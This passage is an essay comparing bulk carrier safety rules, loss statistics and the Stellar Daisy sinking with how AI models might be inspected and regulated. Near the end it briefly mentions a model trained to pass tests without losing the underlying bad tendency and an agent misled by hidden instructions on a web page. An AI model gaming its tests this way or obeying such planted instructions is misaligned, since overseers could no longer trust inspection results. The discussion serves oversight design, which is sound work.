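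If a dangerous model gets out, the remaining option is to protect its likely targets. Software companies can repair the flaws that the model is good at exploiting, and laboratories that make DNA to order can screen their customers more carefully. These measures take time, so a developer that suspects a problem with published weights should warn the authorities immediately, before it knows how serious the problem is.

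## Whether the rules reduced losses

Far fewer bulk carriers sink now than in the early 1990s, although the fleet has more than doubled. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the rules, because over the same years owners bought thousands of new ships and port states inspected more strictly. An AI regulator would also have trouble separating the effect of its rules from other changes, and it would have far fewer failures to count.

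### The record since 1992

INTERCARGO, the shipowners' association, counts losses of bulk carriers over 10,000 deadweight tonnes (a measure of how much a ship can carry) in overlapping ten-year periods. The totals below come from its reports, including *Bulk Carrier Casualty Report 2025* (2025), and from press accounts of other editions: Professional Mariner's *Bulker toll remains high, despite initiatives to increase safety*, International Bulk Journal's *Report on bulk carrier casualties* (2018), gCaptain's *INTERCARGO warns against complacency as liquefaction risk looms over dry bulk shipping* and IIMS's *Cargo liquefaction greatest contributor to seafarer deaths in INTERCARGO bulk carrier report*.

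| Period | Ships lost | Lives lost | Approximate fleet | Ships lost per 1,000 ship-years | Lives lost per 1,000 ship-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | 116 | 618 | 5,475 | 2.1 | 11.3 |
| 2008–2017 | 53 | 202 | 10,400 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 2013–2022 | 26 | 104 | 11,300 | 0.23 | 0.9 |
| 2014–2023 | 21 | 89 | 11,500 | 0.18 | 0.8 |
| 2015–2024 | 20 | 89 | 11,700 | 0.17 | 0.8 |
| 2016–2025 | 17 | 71 | 12,000 | 0.14 | 0.6 |

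The rates are rough because they rely on approximate fleet sizes. The first row uses the fleet at the end of its period, and the second uses the fleet in 2013. The other rows assume steady growth from 2013 to the 12,544 ships that INTERCARGO reports for December 2024. Dry Cargo International's *INTERCARGO highlights progress and priorities in bulk carrier safety* gives 13,669 for a year later, and a 9 per cent rise in one year suggests that the two figures cover different sets of ships. But no plausible correction would change the main result, a fall of about 93 per cent in the rate of losses.

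Average deaths per lost ship fell only slightly, from 5.3 in the first period to 4.2 in the last. This small drop may not mean that water alarms and better lifeboats failed, because the average combines very different accidents. Grounding was the most common reported cause in 2015–2024, accounting for nine ships, or 45 per cent of the total, but no deaths. Four other ships accounted for 77 of the 89 deaths.

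The numbers are so small that one ship can create an apparent trend. Deaths fell by 18 between the last two editions, from 89 to 71. That is the number who died on the *Bulk Jupiter*, which sank in January 2015 and so dropped out of the ten-year window. Ship losses and deaths can also move in opposite directions. From 1996 to 1997, losses fell from 12 ships to seven while deaths rose from 49 to 75, according to *Reduction in bulk carrier losses reported in 1997*.

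INTERCARGO and Joseph Thuillier of the International Transport Workers' Federation drew opposite conclusions from the same figures. Deaths on bulk carriers fell from 43 in 1999 to 23 in 2000, then rose to 64 in 2001, when two sinkings killed 55 people. INTERCARGO argued in 2002 that the long-term decline suggested the new rules were starting to work. Thuillier thought the changes to the rules were superficial and wanted owners to scrap every bulk carrier aged 30 or more, as Professional Mariner reported.

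### The fall in 1992 and the rise in 1994

Losses fell to two in the year after the IMO's 1991 resolution, which only stressed existing standards. The Enhanced Survey Programme probably explains little of the drop, because although some classification societies introduced the surveys early, IACS did not make them a common requirement until July 1993.

Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the drop to two losses in 1992. If losses averaged 12 a year and happened independently, a year with two or fewer would occur about once in 2,000 years. Perhaps frightened owners repaired their worst ships or kept them out of bad weather. But the figures are doubtful. *IMO and the safety of bulk carriers* gives 12 losses in 1990, 13 in 1991, two in 1992 and 15 in 1994, a total of 42. It gives 97 losses for 1990 to 1994, which would leave an impossible 55 for 1993. Some of these counts must cover a narrower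 group of accidents than others, and the count for 1992 may be one of the narrower ones.

Losses rose again in 1994. Seven bulk carriers had major casualties in the first seven months, and four of these involved plate failure or the ship's disappearance. Of the 15 total losses that year, 40 per cent followed plate failure. If extra care did cause the earlier drop, the effect was short-lived, and ships with old steel were still in service.

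The rise does not show that the enhanced surveys had failed, because it was too early to judge them. They followed a five-year cycle, so only about 30 per cent of the fleet would have been due for a full survey between July 1993 and the end of 1994. The working group that Australia coordinated for the IMO expected the programme to be effective only once the whole fleet had gone through it.

### Japan's estimate of the survey's effect

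In its 2002 safety study, Japan tried to measure the effect by comparing deaths per ship-year from accidents in which water entered the ship between 1978–1993 and 1994–2000. It treated the reduction as the effect of the enhanced surveys, but acknowledged that the figure also included the effects of port state control and the International Safety Management Code, which it could not separate out. The code requires shipping companies to have a system for managing safety.

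The comparison has biases in both directions. The earlier period includes the peak years of 1990 and 1991, which prompted the new rules. Some improvement was likely after that even if nobody had acted, so the comparison may overstate the surveys' effect. But the fleet was also getting older, which should have raised the death rate and hidden some of the benefit.

Chapter XII had been in force only since July 1999, too recently for its effects to show in the records, so Japan relied on its experts' judgement. They expected chapter XII and stronger hatch covers together to save 0.14 lives over an average new ship's service, or one life for every seven ships. For existing ships, they expected chapter XII to save 0.047 lives per ship, or one for every 21. They assumed that chapter XII would save no lives in cases where a hatch cover had come loose and washed away.

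Japan then combined the two effects:

Remaining risk = old risk × (1 − survey effect) × (1 − design effect)

Suppose, only for illustration, that the surveys prevent half of the deaths and the design rules prevent 80 per cent of the rest. Out of 100 deaths, 50 would remain after the surveys and 10 after the design rules.

The formula assumes that the design rules work just as well on the ships the surveys fail to protect, but they may not. A ship with badly rusted frames that a surveyor missed may also have a rusted bulkhead, which has to hold when the frames give way. If the design rules saved only half of the lives on such ships, 25 deaths would remain instead of 10. Japan described its assumption as a simple one, and the formula is useful for a first estimate, but multiplying the two protections exaggerates the benefit when the same neglect weakens both.

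### Newer ships and freight rates

Ships aged fifteen or more accounted for 89 per cent of casualties in the 1990s, so a younger fleet would have had fewer losses under any rules. But the fleet was ageing in the 1990s, so replacing old ships with new ones cannot explain an improvement in that decade. The average bulk carrier was under nine years old in 1980, more than 14 in 1996 and 15.2 by about 2001. Freight rates had been low for years, which discouraged owners from ordering new ships and tempted them to save on maintenance.

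In 1995 Lloyd's Register warned that bulk carriers had historically been most at risk between the ages of 14 and 18, and that many more would reach that age within about three years unless owners scrapped large numbers of them. The fleet grew older, but no wave of losses like that of 1990 and 1991 followed. This is probably the best evidence that closer surveys and port inspections helped prevent losses.

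Fleet renewal matters much more after 2001. The fleet grew from 5,475 ships in 2001 to about 10,400 in 2013, so even if owners scrapped none, at least 47 per cent of the 2013 fleet had joined since 2001. A boom in freight rates in the mid-2000s had led owners to order many ships.

A rough calculation suggests that fleet renewal could account for much of the fall in losses but probably not all of it. Ships under fifteen years old had 11 per cent of the casualties in the 1990s. If they made up half of the fleet, their casualty rate was 22 per cent of the average (0.11 ÷ 0.5), and replacing every older ship with a younger one would have reduced losses by 78 per cent. Losses actually fell by about 93 per cent, even though the fleet still includes old ships.

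The rules may also have encouraged owners to replace old ships. An owner who had to strengthen a bulkhead on a fifteen-year-old ship had a reason to scrap it, and the replacement had to meet chapter XII. If so, some of the benefit of a younger fleet came from the rules, and a calculation based on age alone cannot separate the two effects.

If the hull rules worked, structural losses should have fallen more than losses from other causes. In 1994, six bulk carriers sank after plate failure and one disappeared, while eight were lost in other ways. In 2015–2024, INTERCARGO attributed only one loss to structural failure, while other causes averaged about two a year. Structural losses therefore fell much more than the others. But 1994 was a bad year for plate failure, newer hulls would have produced the same pattern, and INTERCARGO's categories are unstable. Its newest edition counts four "flooding"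 losses in a decade that mostly overlaps with the one covered by the previous edition.

INTERCARGO credits the fall in losses to constant learning, training, design, technology and compliance with the rules, and does not try to separate their effects. On this evidence, the rules probably prevented many deaths, especially by keeping old ships from sinking in the 1990s, but nobody can reliably estimate how many.

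### The *Stellar Daisy*

The only structural loss from 2015 to 2024 was the *Stellar Daisy*, which had been through the enhanced surveys. It was built as an oil tanker in 1993 and converted into a very large ore carrier in 2008 and 2009. It sank on 31 March 2017 in rough but ordinary weather, about five minutes after its crew reported that a ballast tank was flooding.

The Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator's *Stellar Daisy Casualty Investigation Report* (2019) traces the trouble to the ship's conversion. The Korean Register (KR), the ship's classification society, approved the design using calculations that assumed the fifteen-year-old steel still had its original thickness. KR's rules did not require an assessment of fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated loads, and KR judged that the main loads on the hull had changed little.

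Surveyors had several chances to notice a problem. When the ship went into dry dock in 2011, two years after the conversion, workers repaired cracks in several ballast tanks. They replaced corroded steel in 2012 and about 130 sections of stiffener in a single tank in 2015. Each time, KR's surveyors reported no areas of concern from the close-up inspections and thickness measurements. KR's official report for 2015 left out the steel repairs, although the surveyor had recorded them in their own notes.

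The inspections found the damage, but nobody investigated why a recently converted ship kept cracking. Yards replaced the damaged steel with new pieces made to the original design. These pieces were often short, and the extra welds they needed created new points of stress. The Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator lists the failure to investigate the cracking among the likely causes of the sinking.

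The reporting also failed. In March 2016 the master found that a bulkhead had buckled across almost the full width of the ballast tanks. The company's superintendent decided in May that the repair needed a shipyard, yet the ship sailed to Brazil, loaded ore and carried it to China before repairs began in August. Investigators found no evidence that KR had heard about the damage before then. KR did not tell the flag state about the damage, although their agreement required it to.

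Chapter XII's rule on surviving a flooded hold also had a gap. On the *Stellar Daisy*, most holds lay behind tanks, more than 11.5 metres in from the side, so under the IMO's interpretation only the first hold had to be considered. The tank that flooded could take 24,000 tonnes of water. Calculations for a separate treaty showed that the ship should float with that tank full, but no rule required anyone to check whether the hull was strong enough to survive the flooding. KR's analysis after the sinking found that flooding the tank in heavy weather would have buckled the deck between the hatches and spread the damage.

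The exact sequence is an inference, since the ship sank in water more than 3,400 metres deep and only two people survived, but the condition of similar ships supports it. Inspectors found 131 cracks in the side and bottom stiffeners of the company's converted ore carriers, most of them after the *Stellar Daisy* had sunk. Searching those ships after the 2011 repairs might have revealed the pattern six years earlier.

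The Marshall Islands was also the ship's flag state, so it had a reason to direct criticism elsewhere. Its report does, however, criticise the country's own registration process, which had accepted the ship without an inspection or a technical review of the conversion.

### Cargo that turns to liquid

The deadliest hazard of recent years has been cargo that liquefies, which can sink a ship even if a surveyor has measured every frame and found nothing wrong. Some fine-grained ores contain enough water to behave like a liquid when the ship's motion shakes them. The cargo then flows to one side as the ship rolls and does not flow all the way back, so the ship leans further with each roll until it capsizes.

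This process, called liquefaction, accounted for half of all deaths in 2008–2017 and 52 per cent in 2016–2025. IIMS lists the cases since 2009:

| Cargo and origin | Ships | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel ore from Indonesia | 8 | 119 |
| Bauxite from Malaysia | 1 | 18 |
| Nickel ore from the Philippines (2026) | 1 | 6 |
| Iron ore fines from India | 2 | 1 |

An IMO code first adopted in 1965 covers cargoes that may liquefy. The safeguard is a laboratory test to show that the cargo's moisture content is below its transportable moisture limit, the most water it can safely contain at sea. The certificate for the *Stellar Daisy*'s last cargo gave a moisture content of 9.23 per cent and a limit of 11.44 per cent, and investigators thought liquefaction was unlikely to have started the sinking.

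They still criticized the testing arrangements. The terminal's own laboratory did the tests, with approval from the Brazilian authorities, and the terminal did not let masters or their representatives sample the stockpile. The shipper, who wanted the ore to leave, therefore controlled the evidence that it was safe. A hull surveyor at least works for an organization that answers to the flag state. SOLAS also has a rule for flooded holds, but it does not require a bulk carrier to stay upright if its cargo turns to liquid.

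Even a fall in these deaths may have little to do with safety rules. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020 to promote domestic processing, and the ban may have prevented some accidents by reducing the trade. Anyone judging the moisture tests by the number of sinkings would have to account for the ban.

### Measuring whether an AI inspection works

Bulk carriers once sank often enough that a regulator who halved the risk could see evidence of it almost at once. With an average of 12 losses a year, six or fewer would occur by chance in only about 5 per cent of years.

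Serious AI failures might be much rarer than bulk carrier losses. Suppose one happens every five years on average, and inspections cut that to one every ten years. It would take fifteen years without a failure to rule out the old rate with 95 per cent confidence. Even with the inspections working, there would be only a 22 per cent chance of going that long without one. Three or four years without a failure would be very weak evidence that the inspections worked, and a single disaster would not prove that they were useless.

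A regulator would therefore need signals that appear sooner and more often. The following are suggestions based on the ship record.

| Signal | Nearest example from ships | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deliberately planted faults that inspectors find | Simulating water to test an alarm | New faults may not resemble planted ones |
| Faults that only a second inspector finds | A port officer finding defects on a recently surveyed ship | Both inspectors may miss the same things |
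| Near misses per million tasks | Cracks on ships that reached port | Better monitoring increases the count |
| Time between someone noticing a fault and the regulator hearing of it | Five months for the *Stellar Daisy*'s buckled bulkhead to reach its classification society | It leaves out faults that nobody reports |
| Faults that return after a repair | Repeated cracking in the same tanks | A developer may describe each one as new |

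The most direct way to measure the inspectors' detection rate is to plant faults in some models and count how many the inspectors find. If they find 45 out of 50, their detection rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 78 to 97 per cent. The inspectors should not know which models contain the faults, or they will search those models harder than usual.

Two inspectors who examine the same model separately can also help estimate how many faults both have missed. If one finds *A* faults, the other finds *B*, and *C* of the faults are the same, the estimated total is

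*N* = *A* × *B* / *C*

If two inspectors find 20 and 15 faults, with 10 in common, the total is about 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain undetected. This estimate assumes that the inspectors work independently. If both rely on the same tests, they will find and miss the same faults, and the estimate will be too low.

Reports of near misses should rise when an inspection scheme begins, because people start looking for them. To tell whether behaviour has also become worse, a regulator could keep a random sample of each year's logs and search all the samples again with the newest tools. If the older logs contain just as many near misses as the newer ones, behaviour has not become worse.

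A regulator could also plan a comparison from the start. Japan's researchers had no comparison group because the enhanced surveys applied to bulk carriers everywhere. Every new AI model would get the standard inspection, and a random half would also get a deeper one. The regulator could then compare how many faults users and developers found in each group over the next six months. With perhaps ten major models a year, a clear result would take several years. Ordinary faults are common enough for the comparison to work eventually, but disasters are too rare.

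### Passing the inspection and failing anyway

The *Stellar Daisy* case suggests that a change of use should trigger a new examination of the original design. The ship's approval as an ore carrier relied on steel that had already spent fifteen years in a tanker. A developer could similarly take a model that passed inspection as a chatbot, give it control of a company's computers, and rely on the old safety argument. If the old tests covered only conversation, repeating them would not show whether the model was safe in its new role.

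Repairs need the same scrutiny. When a test exposes bad behaviour, a developer can train the model on similar examples until it passes. This may remove the underlying tendency or only teach the model to behave well in situations that look like the test. An inspector who only repeats the test would accept either result, much as surveyors accepted new steel in a tank that kept cracking. A sensible rule would require a developer to investigate the cause when a similar fault appears a second time, and to look for it in related models. Developers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does, so the inspector may have to accept tests in unfamiliar situations instead.

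Cargo liquefaction shows that a danger can lie outside the object being inspected. Similarly, an AI agent may be safe until it reads a web page with hidden instructions or works with other agents that nobody tested alongside it. The customer who supplies the documents and tools may be the only one who can check them, and may be as reluctant to delay the work as an ore shipper is to delay a cargo. Inspectors could test how well the agent handles hostile material, which would be like requiring a ship to stay upright when its cargo liquefies.

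To notice such gaps, a regulator could sort every serious incident by whether inspectors looked for the fault and missed it, found it and let it pass, or never looked for it. The first calls for better tests, the second for stricter pass marks, and the third for a wider inspection. Of the 20 bulk carriers lost in 2015–2024, only one had the kind of structural failure that enhanced surveys are meant to prevent, though it accounted for a quarter of the deaths. Measuring more steel would not have helped most of the other ships.

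The third group will always be incomplete, since it includes only failures that have already happened. A regulator could reserve part of each inspection, perhaps a fifth of the time, for faults not on the checklist, and let the inspectors choose where to look. They would often find nothing, and developers would complain that they could not prepare. But if inspectors found a new kind of fault, the regulator could add a standard test for it before it caused an accident.
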